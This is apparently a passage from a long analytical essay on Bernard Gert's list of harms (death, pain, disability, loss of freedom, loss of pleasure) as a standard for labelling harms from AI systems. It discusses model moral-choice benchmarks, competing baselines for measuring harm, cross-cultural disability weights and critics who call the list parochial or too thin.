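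The labels also record only that an action breaks a rule. Freezing the gambler's account deprives him of freedom, but it may keep him from losing his money and, with it, much more freedom. People can agree on the label and still disagree about whether this justifies freezing the account.

Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models, all now long out of date, on the scenarios. They asked each question in six forms, varying the wording and the order of the actions, because these changes alone often alter a model's answer. In the clear scenarios, most models chose the better action, and the exceptions were mainly the smallest models. The scenarios in which at least a quarter of the models strongly preferred the worse action often involved sport or games, such as faking a foul in basketball or taking a shortcut in a marathon.

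In the ambiguous scenarios most models were uncertain, as one would hope. But GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences, which largely agreed. All four, for instance, refused to help a terminally ill mother in constant pain to end her life. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that these leanings came from preference training. If so, the training taught the models to take one side on questions where Gert thought rational people could disagree.

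### Adding irrelevant details

A label is of little use if it changes with irrelevant details. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tests for this by placing a short story before each MoralChoice scenario. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a station. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. The scenario then begins with "Later", so the story has no bearing on what to do.

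In the ambiguous scenarios, the stories changed the probability of choosing an action by about 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the kind of story. The changes went in both directions and partly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at a model's average answer could miss them. The results for the clear scenarios are below.

| Model | Chance of following the rule, no story | With a neutral story | With an unpleasant story |
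|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 96% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Llama's 30-point fall is the most striking result, but the neutral story alone produced a 21-point fall. Most of the effect therefore came from adding text of any kind, and only about nine points came from the text being unpleasant. Three of the four models are very small by current standards, and GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so the table is poor evidence about the best models of late 2026.

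A related experiment is more worrying, because its task is closer to labelling. The same models judged 500 everyday actions by other people as good, acceptable or wrong. After an unpleasant story, GPT-4.1's average probability of answering "wrong" rose from 55 to 87 per cent, and Gemma's rose from 51 to almost 100 per cent. So a model can choose consistently between two actions but still change how it classifies a single action.

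Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and letting Qwen reason before answering made little difference. In one case, Qwen reasoned that the earlier experience might have put the user in a bad mood and affected the decision. It seems to have been predicting what a person would do instead of judging what they should do. Asking narrow factual questions, such as whether anyone will lose an ability, might make models less likely to do this, but neither study tested that by having models answer the ten labelling questions.

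### An order of victims, not of harms

When every option harms someone, a system needs priorities as well as labels. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow priorities they are given. They wrote 90 dilemmas about situations such as runaway trolleys, overcrowded lifeboats and scarce medical care, and ran them on ten models with 4 to 26 billion parameters.

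CORDA ranks victims, with humans above animals and animals above robots, but it doesn't rank kinds of harm, such as death against pain or disability against loss of freedom. In two of its four orderings, the model's task is to minimise harm to each group in turn. The other two put a ban on directly harming members of a group ahead of minimising the total harm to that group. One ordering of each type also includes avoiding harm to the model itself, at a fairly low priority.

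The scoring makes each rule outweigh all the rules below it combined. In the simplest version, with three rules, the lowest has a weight of 1, the next has 2 and the highest has 4. A model that fully satisfies only the highest rule scores 4/7, while one that fully satisfies only the lower two scores 3/7.

Applying a strict order like this to Gert's list would distort his account. With death at the top, any increase in the risk of death would outweigh any amount of pain. Paul, the patient described earlier, could then never choose the riskier surgery to avoid a lifelong ache, although Gert's account allows it.

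Without instructions, nine of the ten models behaved most like someone who puts avoiding direct harm first. Instructions had less effect than one might expect. All ten would usually pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people toward one, but when saving the five meant pushing a man in front of the trolley, nine refused more than half the time, even when told to minimise the number of humans harmed. Across the benchmark, each model chose the wrong action by the standard of its instructions in 14 to 27 per cent of cases.

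Some of these failures are reassuring. Most people would not want a hospital's AI system to kill a healthy patient for his organs because a user's list of priorities required it, and Singh and colleagues agree that users shouldn't be able to override safety training at will. Others are mistakes. Command R 7B chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, and explained that this put human life first because the robots could rescue people later.

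The models also followed simple prohibitions more reliably than instructions to compare totals. That is encouraging for applying Gert's moral rules, which are prohibitions, but less so for applying his test of an adequate reason, which requires comparing harms and benefits. Larger models may do better at both. Famous trolley problems may also have been in the models' training data, so their answers to those problems may not show what they would do elsewhere.

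### Weights and probabilities

Gert's list doesn't include weights for comparing one harm with another. A yes-or-no label for pain would be the same for a day's headache and a lifetime of headaches. Rational people rank the harms differently, so any weights a developer chooses to produce a single harm score will favour some people's rankings over others'. Reporting a separate estimate for each of the five harms and letting the person affected compare them would be more faithful to Gert.

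The list also doesn't settle how likely a harm must be. Both Gert's definition and the risk clause in the older editions of the psychiatric manual refer to a "significantly" increased risk without giving a number. This vagueness is tolerable when one person is deciding about her own life, but more troublesome when a chatbot gives the same advice to millions. Suppose it recommends a supplement that kills one user in a million, and 20 million people take it. No user runs a risk that most people would call significant, so none of them needs a reason to take it, but the developer can expect 20 deaths. Asking the first question in the procedure would reveal nothing wrong in any of these conversations, and the developer would notice the problem only by adding up their effects.

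### Worse off than what?

The hardest thing to specify is the baseline, the situation we compare a person's condition with to decide whether something harmed her. Four of Gert's harms are losses, and a loss requires a comparison. Pain doesn't require a baseline, because a person in agony is suffering a harm even if she was in agony yesterday too.

*Harm* (Rabenberg, 2015) examines the three main baselines philosophers have proposed. On the historical view, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she was before. On the counterfactual view, it harms her if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On non-comparative views, it harms her if it leaves her in a bad state, which we might define as one below some acceptable level.

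Rabenberg imagines a patient who is 10 units below an acceptable level in some respect, and whose doctor brings her up to 5 units below. Suppose instead that a chatbot suggests exercises for her injured hand, and they bring its strength from 10 units below the acceptable level to 5 below. Suppose also that if the chatbot had told her to see a physiotherapist, she would have gone and ended up only 2 units below. Whether the chatbot's advice harmed her depends on the baseline used for comparison.

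| Baseline | Level | Her result compared with it | Harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her hand before the advice | −10 | 5 better | No |
| Her hand if the chatbot had referred her | −2 | 3 worse | Yes |
| An acceptable level of strength | 0 | 5 worse | Yes |

The facts are the same in every row. A company could truthfully report that users' hands improve after they talk to its chatbot, and a critic could truthfully report that the chatbot keeps them from recovering properly.

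Each baseline also has its own difficulties. The acceptable-level view implies that the patient is harmed even if nobody could have done more for her, and Rabenberg finds this implausible. It also fails to count a brain injury that leaves a genius with average intelligence as a harm, since average intelligence isn't a bad state. The historical view does count that injury as a harm. But *Harm as negative prudential value* points out that the historical view can't account for harm to people who never receive a benefit that was on its way, such as a dying man whose medicine a thief steals before it reaches him.

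The counterfactual view counts the theft as a harm, but it also seems to count things that aren't harms. If a stranger walks past with a spare $10 and doesn't give it to you, you are worse off than you would have been if he had. By the same reasoning, a chatbot would harm its users whenever it gave a good answer instead of a slightly better one. The view can also miss real harms. Suppose a chatbot talks a man into sending his savings to a fraudster, and a second fraudster would have taken them an hour later. The man ends up no worse off than he would have been without the chatbot, yet the chatbot surely harmed him.

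Computer scientists have tried to make the comparison precise enough for a machine to calculate. Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2022) measure the harm of an action by how far its outcome falls short of what would have happened under a default action. They count the shortfalls separately from the benefits, so helping one person doesn't cancel out hurting another. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with a disease die without treatment. One drug saves 20 of them and hurts nobody. Another saves all 30 but kills 10 others who would have lived without it. Ten patients in every 100 die with either drug, but if no treatment is the default, only the second drug does any harm. A trial that counted deaths would show no difference between the drugs, so calculating harm this way requires a model of what would have happened to each patient.

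Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2022) use a default *level* of well-being instead. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than an alternative would have caused. Passing a stranger without giving him $10 then does him no harm, because not receiving the money doesn't put him below the default. They also use a more refined account of causation than "it wouldn't have happened otherwise", so on their account the first fraudster harmed the man even though a second was waiting.

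Both definitions make the choice of default explicit, but someone still has to choose it. In the example of the injured hand, Richens and colleagues' measure gives a harm of 3 units if the default is referring the patient to a physiotherapist, and zero if the default is saying nothing and her hand would then have stayed at −10. Under the definition by Beckers and his co-authors, the chatbot harmed her if the default level is a normal hand, but not if it is the hand she started with.

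Some philosophers would avoid these problems by defining harm in terms of the affected person's own will or point of view. Seana Shiffrin holds that a harm is a condition that clashes seriously with a person's will. *Harm as negative prudential value* proposes that being harmed means undergoing something that is bad from one's own point of view. On this view, a vegan who unknowingly enjoys a meal containing animal products is harmed, although she feels only pleasure. To apply this standard, a labeller would have to know what each person values, which would bring back much of the dependence on preferences that Gert's list avoids. Rabenberg also raises a good objection to Shiffrin's view. If someone breaks the arm of a man so depressed that he no longer wants anything, the injury does not clash with his will, but it plainly harms him.

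Gert's remarks about health suggest using a person's normal condition as the baseline for disability. On that baseline, the patient with the weak hand is still suffering a harm after the chatbot's advice. Whether the chatbot is responsible for any of that harm is a separate question, and the natural way to answer it is to compare the chatbot's advice with what a careful adviser would have told her. A developer could use both comparisons, with normal health identifying the harm and careful advice determining how much of it to attribute to the system. It would have to choose them before measuring anything, since otherwise it could pick whichever baseline made its product look safest.

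## Is the list parochial?

Gert checked his list by asking his audiences about it, and most of the people who labelled the MoralChoice scenarios lived in the United States, so a critic could reasonably suspect that the list describes only what educated Americans avoid. She might argue that people in some cultures don't regard the five items as harms. She might accept that everyone regards them as harms, but argue that cultures rank them too differently for the list to be much use. Or she might object to who does the judging, because Gert decides whether a reason is adequate by how many otherwise rational people accept it, and researchers tend to find those people in one kind of society.

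### Fasting, martyrdom and honour

Monks fast, martyrs accept death, and duellists have risked their lives over an insult. Such people might deny that hunger or death is a harm, or they might think it is a harm they have a reason to bear. We can often tell which from what they do when they have no such reason.

During Ramadan, Muslims eat and drink nothing from dawn to sunset. The traditional rules excuse people who are ill or travelling, which would make little sense if hunger and danger to health didn't matter. The Jain practice of *sallekhana* is a fast to the death, but Jain texts reserve it for people who face incurable disease, extreme old age, famine or a similar calamity. Jains who accept these texts therefore agree with Gert that a person needs a reason to die.

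Early Christians made a similar distinction. Their account of the death of Polycarp, a bishop whom the Romans burned in the second century, also mentions Quintus, who gave himself up to the authorities and then lost his nerve when he saw the wild animals. The writer adds that Christians do not praise people who hand themselves over. They admired Polycarp because he gave up his life rather than renounce his faith, and they would not have admired that sacrifice if they had thought life worthless.

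People who died for honour usually had reasons that Gert could recognise. A European officer who refused a duel could lose his friends and his career. Avoiding disgrace was a benefit because it spared him mental pain and kept opportunities open. Plenty of otherwise sensible men thought that worth the risk. But Gert would have to call a man irrational if he would rather die than be dishonoured even when he would feel no shame and nobody would find out, because he would gain nothing by dying.

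The ancient Stoics would disagree with Gert's list mainly about the word "harm". They held that only vice is bad and that pain, illness and death are "indifferent", but they also thought that a wise person chooses health over illness when nothing else is at stake. Gert meant little more than this by calling illness a harm.

Loss of pleasure is the item most open to the charge of parochialism. Ascetics in several traditions regard pleasure as a trap and avoid it even when they could have it without giving anything up. They usually give a reason, for example that enjoyment leads to craving and craving to suffering. A culture whose members thought pleasure bad in itself would be a counterexample, but none of these traditions clearly provides one.

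### Whether faith can supply an adequate reason

Gert's blindfold excludes religious beliefs from the justification of morality, but not from a person's reasons for her own actions. A martyr who expects eternal life believes she will gain far more than she loses, so she is not personally irrational.

Whether the martyr's death is objectively irrational depends on whether it helps anyone else and on whether there is an afterlife, which no theory of rationality can settle. A friend could correct Anna's mistake about her shin by showing her an X-ray, but nobody can show the martyr whether there is an afterlife. An adviser can still help with facts people can check. If a Muslim man with diabetes asks a chatbot to plan his Ramadan fast, it can explain what fasting does to his blood sugar and mention that Islam excuses the sick from fasting. He may then conclude that his faith gives him less reason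 to take the risk than he had thought.

Obedience is harder for Gert to accommodate. In seventeenth-century Japan, officials ordered suspected Christians to step on an image of Christ or Mary, and tortured or killed some who refused. Suppose a woman refused only because she thought God forbade it, expecting no reward and believing that nobody would ever hear of it. Her refusal benefits nobody, so she has no reason for it in Gert's sense and it is irrational, even if millions of sensible people admire it.

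Gert could point to the guilt she would have felt if she had stepped on the image, but this works no better than it did for the scholar and her dictionary. Otherwise, he could avoid the verdict only if she thought that God would be hurt, since a benefit to anyone can be a reason. Many believers would reject his verdict, as would many atheists who would die rather than betray a principle. Gert's account of reasons is therefore more open to the charge of parochialism than his list of harms is.

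### Moral concerns beyond harm

Some researchers think that Westerners overestimate how much of morality concerns harm. The editorial *Culture and morality* summarises three moral codes that the anthropologist Richard Shweder distinguished: autonomy, which concerns individual rights and justice; community, which concerns duties within a group, including those that come with a person's status; and divinity, which concerns sacred order and the purity of body and soul. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt later subdivided these codes into five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one of the stories he tested people with, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Nobody in the story gets hurt, yet many people call the family's behaviour wrong.

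The psychologist Kurt Gray replies that people who condemn such acts do see harm in them. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, argue that moral judgements in all cultures share a focus on perceived harm. People everywhere build their perceptions of harm from intention, causation and suffering, but their culture influences where they find these. Gray writes in his book that "all people judge acts as wrong based on how harmful they feel" (quoted in Deseret News, 2025). One of Shweder's own examples fits this view well. Brahmans in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly. Eating fish looks harmless to most Americans, but the Brahmans believed that it would arouse the widow's sexual desires and that she would offend her dead husband's spirit.

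People may also disagree about who can be a victim. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies in which people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm predicted their moral judgements. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than Haidt's foundations did. The studies covered four groups of possible victims: the environment, the powerful, "the Othered" and the divine. So some people do think that God can be wronged or hurt. The studies compare liberals with conservatives, so they are weaker evidence about differences between countries.

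The dispute is unresolved. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* describes the evidence for exactly five foundations as mixed, but holds that people do distinguish norms about harm from norms about fairness and loyalty. Gray's theory also has a weakness that more studies of the same kind may not remove. People may call an act harmful because they already condemn it. If so, researchers would find perceived harm alongside every moral judgement without showing that it had caused any of them.

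Gert's list of harms could be right whether Haidt or Gray is correct, because it describes what people avoid for themselves, while Haidt's evidence is about which acts they condemn. Someone who thinks it wrong to burn a flag even when nobody suffers still avoids being burned himself. If Haidt is right, Gert's ten moral rules leave out much of what many people regard as morality, which is a problem for his claim to describe *common* morality. If Gray is right, many moral disagreements are about facts, such as whether a dead husband can take offence. Gert always thought that most moral disagreements were of this kind.

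But Gray's theory doesn't show that everyone accepts Gert's five harms. People may feel that an insult to the sacred order is harmful without thinking that anyone has lost an ability or felt pain. A developer who asked people around the world what feels harmful would get a much longer list than Gert's, and parts of it would conflict.

### What no culture can ignore

Moor gives a reason to expect cultures to agree on a few basic values. Every culture has to feed its members and raise its children, and people can't do this without some ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security. A culture that completely neglected these things would not survive long, and neither would a person who did. This would explain why all known cultures care about them, even though they eat, dress and worship differently.

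Moor also warns against what he calls the Many/Any Fallacy, concluding that any alternative is acceptable because many are. A travel agent can send a passenger from Boston to Madrid by many routes, but not through the centre of the Earth. Similarly, the variety of human customs doesn't show that a culture could have no aversion to death or injury.

The argument is convincing for a minimum. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing, which helps explain why almost everyone evolved to feel pain and dislike it. But a culture can survive while giving these values very little weight, or while protecting only some of its members. Moor accepts that cultures may distribute these goods unequally. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, disabling many women, and Chinese civilisation flourished. The mothers who did this generally knew that it hurt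 and wanted to improve their daughters' chances of marriage, so the practice is evidence that a culture can accept a great deal of disability, not that anyone thought disability harmless.

What helps a culture survive may even be bad for its members. A city whose young men are eager to die in battle may outlast one whose young men run away. The argument from survival also supports some items on Gert's list better than others. People need to enjoy food and sex if they are to eat and have children, but a culture could forbid music and dancing and still survive indefinitely. So Moor's argument shows at most that every lasting culture gives some weight to most of the items. Showing that cultures also rank them similarly would require evidence about how people compare them.

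### How far countries agree about severity

The best evidence comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. It relies on disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. Living for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as much as losing two years of life. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that a panel of ten health experts produced the first large set of weights, for the 1996 edition, and that critics objected to the panel's small size.

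For the 2010 edition, researchers asked the public instead. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 from 167 countries answered online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which was healthier. The researchers then used these choices to calculate a severity score for each problem, much as a reward model learns to score answers from judges' choices.

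The countries agreed closely. Each survey's scores had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the scores from all the surveys together (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship), except in Bangladesh, where it was about 0.75. The correlation was 0.89 between online respondents, 93 per cent of whom had gone beyond secondary school, and people in Tanzania, 35 per cent of whom had no schooling. The figures for individual countries are slightly too high, because each country's answers were also part of the total. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people in different cultures have quite different notions of what is wrong with a broken hip or constant back pain.

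Later surveys found larger differences, especially in East Asia. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, asked 37,318 people in Japan the same kind of questions. The resulting weights again correlated highly with the global weights then in use, at 0.88, but for 55 of the 226 conditions compared, the two differed by more than a factor of two. Some examples are below.

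| Condition | Weight in Japan | Global weight |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated spinal injury at the neck | 0.707 | 0.732 |
| Severe long-term effects of a stroke | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| Kidney failure treated with dialysis | 0.278 | 0.571 |
| Living with an invasive device or drain | 0.512 | 0.143 |
| Loss of a toe | 0.080 | 0.006 |
| Mild anaemia | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The toe has the most striking ratio, with a Japanese weight 13 times the global one, but both weights are small, so the figures for dialysis and the drain matter more. Dialysis is about four times as severe as living with a drain by the global weights, but the drain is nearly twice as severe as dialysis by the Japanese weights. A patient choosing between treatments that led to one or the other could get opposite advice depending on which weights her doctor used.

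Some of these differences are probably mistakes. The Japanese respondents rated a moderate infection as worse than a severe one, and Nomura and colleagues suspect the translation caused this. When the survey repeated a pair of descriptions, people changed their answer about 22 per cent of the time. *Eliciting national and subnational sets of disability weights in mainland China* (2022), a survey with 468,541 respondents, also has an odd result. Its weights make complete deafness milder than severe hearing loss, as Hampton, Haigh and colleagues point out in *Letter to the editor* (2024). The Chinese researchers attribute the largest shifts to the difficulty of telling mild conditions apart.

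One difference looks more cultural. Respondents in both Japan and China tended to give mental disorders lower severity ratings than the global weights. An older study of 241 doctors, policymakers and patients in 14 countries also found that those in Japan ranked depression and drug dependence relatively low, and amputation and blindness relatively high. A translation error in one survey wouldn't explain all three results. But even people who rate depression as fairly mild can agree that it involves mental pain and a loss of pleasure, so the results are evidence against a universal ranking, not against the list.

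People probably agree less about harm than these surveys suggest. Respondents judged who was *healthier*, not who was worse off, partly because the researchers expected health to be the more universal notion. A pianist and a singer can agree that losing a finger is a small loss of health, though it would end only the pianist's career. Respondents also didn't make some comparisons that matter to Gert, such as weighing pain against loss of freedom. In the 2010 surveys, only some of the online respondents compared illness with death. Nomura and colleagues asked similar questions in Japan, but the answers split about evenly however severe the illness was, so they used the earlier international answers to fix the scale. We therefore don't know whether Japanese people would give up more or less of their lives than others to avoid a disability.

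Overall, the evidence fits Gert's view that rational people rank the harms differently, but only within limits. Nobody's weights rank mild anaemia as worse than a broken neck. There is much room for disagreement between such extremes, and a developer who used a single global ranking would be choosing convenience over accuracy. The project's researchers made that choice openly in the 2015 edition, *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, where they wrote that they would keep using average weights for global comparisons even if communities differed systematically. That is sensible for comparing countries, but an assistant advising one patient doesn't need an average when it can ask her how she ranks the harms.

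### Disability as difference

Some people in Gert's own culture also reject an item on the list. In a 2016 book, the American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that having a physical disability is a way of being different, like being gay, and doesn't by itself make a person worse off. She accepts that disabilities are bad in some respects, since a deaf woman, for example, can't enjoy birdsong. But a man can't bear children, and we don't conclude that being male is a misfortune. Many disabled people value their disabilities, and Barnes thinks we should believe them instead of assuming that they have made the best of a bad situation. In her view, disabled people are often worse off because of how others treat them.

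The disability weights give Barnes some support. In the 2010 surveys, complete deafness had a weight of only 0.033, slightly below the weight for tension headaches. Critics complained about the wording of some descriptions, and later surveys in four European countries used a description of severe hearing loss that mentioned the social isolation it can cause. According to Nomura and colleagues, the weights then rose, as expected. Respondents apparently thought that much of what is bad about deafness is being cut off from other people, which depends partly on whether those people learn to sign.

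The weights also come mostly from people who don't have the conditions they are judging. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* describes a continuing debate about whether patients or the general public should value states of health. One argument for asking the public is that patients adapt to an illness and may then underestimate what they have lost. Barnes would answer that patients may know more than the public about what living with the illness is like.

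Gert has a good reply in the case of people who *become* disabled, since they lose an ability they had. If a hearing woman planned to destroy her hearing on a whim, her friends would try to stop her. This doesn't imply that deaf people have bad lives, since someone can lack one ability and gain a language, a community and a great deal of happiness.

Barnes can explain the friends' advice differently. Going deaf is disruptive, because the woman would have to learn new ways to work and talk to people. Moving suddenly to a country where she didn't speak the language would also be disruptive, even if living there isn't bad. To choose between the two explanations, we need to consider someone who never had to adjust, such as a woman who has been deaf since birth. She has lost nothing compared with her own past. She lacks an ability only in comparison with most other human beings, and Gert himself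 insisted that being unusual isn't enough to make a person ill.

The choice of baseline affects what Gert would say if the deaf woman declined an implant that might let her hear. If hearing would be a new ability for her, she is passing up a good and needs no reason. If her deafness is a harm, she is failing to avoid one and does need a reason, though the risks of surgery might be enough. Barnes's objection is strong here, because it is hard to believe that the deaf woman owes anyone an explanation. The simplest solution is to count losing an ability as a harm and leave open whether never having had it is also a harm. An assistant could then warn a user that her headphones were damaging her hearing without treating a deaf user's deafness as a problem to solve.

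A painful condition, by contrast, is harmful on Gert's list even if a person has had it since birth and loses no ability. Some disabled people value a painful condition overall, as Barnes notes, but they can still think its pain is bad.

### Whose agreement counts

Even if everyone agreed on a list of harms, that might not show that everyone *ought* to accept the list. The bioethicist Carson Strong separates the descriptive claim that people in all cultures share a common morality from the normative claim that a common morality is justified. He thinks nobody has successfully defended the descriptive claim for all cultures and times, and that a morality can be justified without being universal. He proposes that each country could base its medical ethics on the morality its people share.

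One objection to a universal morality is that some of its rules depend on local practices. Robert Baker, another bioethicist, argued that keeping promises can't be a universal norm because people can make promises only if their language lets them do so by saying certain words. This would be a problem for one of Gert's ten rules, but not for his list of harms, since people can feel pain whatever language they speak.

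Gert can't separate the two claims as easily as Strong does, because he supports the list by appealing to agreement. If a whole society of otherwise rational people saw no need to avoid blindness, he couldn't tell them that they were wrong. Some defenders of common morality count only the views of people who are committed to morality, but this guarantees agreement. Gert therefore depends more than a moral realist would on evidence about actual cultures, which is fairly good for the list of harms.

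It is less clear that Gert has a fair way to judge reasons, because his head count depends on who is asked, and the people researchers have asked so far are not representative of humanity. According to *Global incidence, prevalence, years lived with disability (YLDs), disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)*, the 2021 edition of the disease study still took its weights from surveys in nine countries and an online survey in English, Spanish and Mandarin. About 44 per cent of the online respondents in the 2010 surveys lived in the United States. In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) surveyed households in Lavender Hill, a poor part of Cape Town, to see whether people there agreed with the global weights. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites their survey as evidence that the two sets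 of weights differ significantly.

The choice of population can decide whether an action is irrational. Suppose a country of 10 million people has a dangerous religious festival. One in five of its people think taking part is worth the risk, and nobody elsewhere agrees. If we count only that country, 20 per cent accept their reason for taking part, and it is clearly adequate. If we count the world's 8 billion people, only 0.025 per cent accept it, and taking part looks irrational.

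Counting the whole world would defeat the purpose of the head count, and Culver and Gert's phrase "any significant group" also suggests that the group can be smaller. On that reading, 2 million people at a festival are enough, wherever they live.

If acceptance by any significant group is enough to make a reason adequate, then asking more kinds of people can add adequate reasons but can never remove one. A narrow set of judges will therefore err only by treating unfamiliar choices as irrational. If American labellers agree that a reason is adequate, a developer can rely on that judgment even for users in Indonesia, but should ask some Indonesians before accepting the labellers' judgment that a reason is inadequate.

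The same reading allows too much when people accept a harm under pressure. In parts of India, some widows burned themselves on their husbands' funeral pyres, and many people around them approved. Relatives forced or pressed some of these women, and others faced a miserable life if they refused. If enough otherwise rational people thought escaping such a life was a good enough reason to die, Gert would have to call a widow's choice rationally allowed. He could add that the people who left her with that choice were breaking moral rules. Her death would still be a harm on his list, however many neighbours approved.

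## Is the list too thin?

People may agree about Gert's five harms partly because there are so few. Keulartz, in *Comments on Gert*, calls Gert's account of morality "too minimalist" to guide everyone's behaviour. Ted Bond, another critic whom Wordtrade summarises, argued that morality also aims at good relations among people, which enable them to live rich and self-directed lives. Losing a friend or one's privacy seems bad for a person, but neither loss is on the list by name. Gert would probably answer that such losses are bad because they involve the five harms, as he said of disease and punishment.

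### Losses that aren't on the list by name

False beliefs often harm people through their consequences. A man who thinks a cancerous mole is harmless runs a greater risk of death, and a woman who wrongly thinks her brother hates her suffers mental pain. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia usually suffers no harm. Moor lists knowledge as a separate good because people need it to complete their projects, whatever these are. Gert could reply that people need money for the same reason, and he counted losing money as a loss of freedom. This reply is less convincing for a false belief that makes someone happy, such as a wife's belief that her husband loves her.

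Losing a friend usually causes grief and takes away a source of pleasure. It can also take away some freedom, since friends lend money and look after each other's children. But suppose a man drops his oldest friend for a chatbot he enjoys just as much, and pays for the practical help his friend gave. On Gert's account, an equal pleasure makes up for the one he lost. Most people would think he was still worse off, because his friend cared about him.

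Humiliation normally counts as mental pain, but a person can be humiliated without feeling it. Suppose care workers put a silly hat on a woman with advanced dementia, film her and send the film to their friends. She laughs along and never learns what they did. Putting the hat on her takes away some of her freedom from being acted upon, but sharing the film doesn't obviously cause any of the five harms. The care workers break one of Gert's moral rules by neglecting their duty, which explains why they acted wrongly but not what was bad for her.

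Moor treats loss of privacy as a loss of security. If a company sells people's personal data, they become more likely to lose a job or their insurance, so the sale harms them by Gert's standard even before anyone misuses the data. This explanation is harder to apply to a man who uses a telescope to watch his neighbour undress, tells nobody and dies the next day, because she was never at risk. Gert could plausibly say that the man took away her freedom to decide who sees her, but "freedom" would then cover something very different from being able to leave a room, and labellers would find the word harder to apply consistently.

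### Relying on a machine's judgement

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) considers a university that uses AI to grade essays. One risk it mentions is "epistemic dependency", or relying on the system for one's beliefs and judgements.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about every decision for three years. When the service fails, she can't choose between two flats. She has lost a mental ability, or a volitional one if she can see which flat is better but can't commit herself. Either loss is a disability, which is one of the harms on Gert's list. She has also lost some freedom if she depends on a company that can raise its prices. A driver who has forgotten how to read a map has lost an ability too, but the convenience of satellite navigation is an adequate reason for accepting that loss.

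The list is harder to apply to a boy who has consulted a chatbot since he learned to talk. He may never develop the judgement that the woman lost, and whether this is a harm depends on if we compare him with his own past or with a normal adult. A man who keeps his judgement but never uses it loses nothing on the list, as long as he could start using it again. In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues counted value judgements that weren't really the user's own as a form of disempowerment, even if the user had lost no ability.

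### Damage to institutions

Suppose someone uses an AI system to send a government consultation 10,000 letters from invented citizens. Officials spot the letters and ignore them. People may trust consultations a little less, but nobody can identify a person who is worse off.

Harm to people we can't identify is still harm. Gert's example is a lower speed limit, which certainly deprives millions of drivers of a small freedom but will probably prevent some deaths and injuries, though nobody knows whose. Damage to a court or a health service also counts as harm by Gert's standard if it makes people in general more likely to suffer.

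Gert's moral rules also cover single acts that hurt nobody. He says that deceiving, cheating and breaking the law usually cause harm in a particular case, and always do when people in general break the rules. If everyone knew that they could send fake letters, officials would stop reading letters. The sender has therefore broken the rule against deception without adequate justification. But a developer who checked each conversation only for the five harms would find nothing wrong with this one.

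Keulartz argues that Gert's rules also depend on an idea of fairness that his list doesn't supply. A chess player who loses to a cheat need not suffer more harm than one who loses to a stronger opponent, so harm to the loser can't explain why cheating is wrong. Gert says that rejecting a qualified applicant because of her race deprives her of freedom, but that hiring someone better qualified normally doesn't deprive anyone of an opportunity. The rejected applicant doesn't get the job in either case, and Keulartz says Gert tacitly assumes that employers must give every qualified candidate equal consideration.

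Gert could appeal to his test for exceptions. If everyone knew that employers were allowed to reject people for their race, whole groups would lose opportunities and live with the anxiety of expecting rejection. Hiring the best candidate has no similar effect. This difference explains why discrimination is wrong. But Keulartz seems right that one applicant's loss can be the same in both cases, so anyone who thinks unfair treatment is in itself bad for the applicant needs a longer list of harms.

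### A happy marriage to an undercover officer

LSE's *Knowing What's Good for You* describes a woman called Delphine who believes she has a secure, loving marriage. In fact the police are monitoring her because they have mistaken her for someone else. Her husband is an undercover officer who doesn't care about her, and all her friends are officers too. Suppose she never finds out and is happy until she dies.

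Philosophers more often discuss a businessman who dies believing, falsely, that he is loved and respected. In *Deceived Businessman*, Weijers (2017) traces the example to a 1998 book by Shelly Kagan. The example is a problem for anyone who thinks only experiences matter, because the businessman's experiences are as pleasant as those of a man whose family really loves him.

Some preference-based accounts handle these cases easily. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit describes a "Success Theory", which counts all of a person's preferences about her own life. If Delphine strongly wants not to be deceived, the deception makes her worse off, even though she never finds out. What Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about things she can detect by introspection, so on that view the deception makes no difference.

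Gert's list covers more of Delphine's case than one might expect. She is in no pain and has plenty of pleasure, but her husband shares her bed under a false identity, and she might never have agreed to this if she had known the truth, so he takes away some of her freedom from being acted upon. She also loses some freedom because she can't make an informed decision about whether to stay married, just as the patients in Gert's example lose some because they don't know which hospitals do best. And she loses the chance to find someone who loves her.

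This explains how the officers harm her, but it doesn't show that being happily mistaken is bad in itself. Suppose a mathematician dies proud of her famous theorem, which is false, and nobody ever notices the mistake. Nobody deceived her, and she was always free to check her proof. She suffered none of the five harms, though many people would say her life went less well than she thought.

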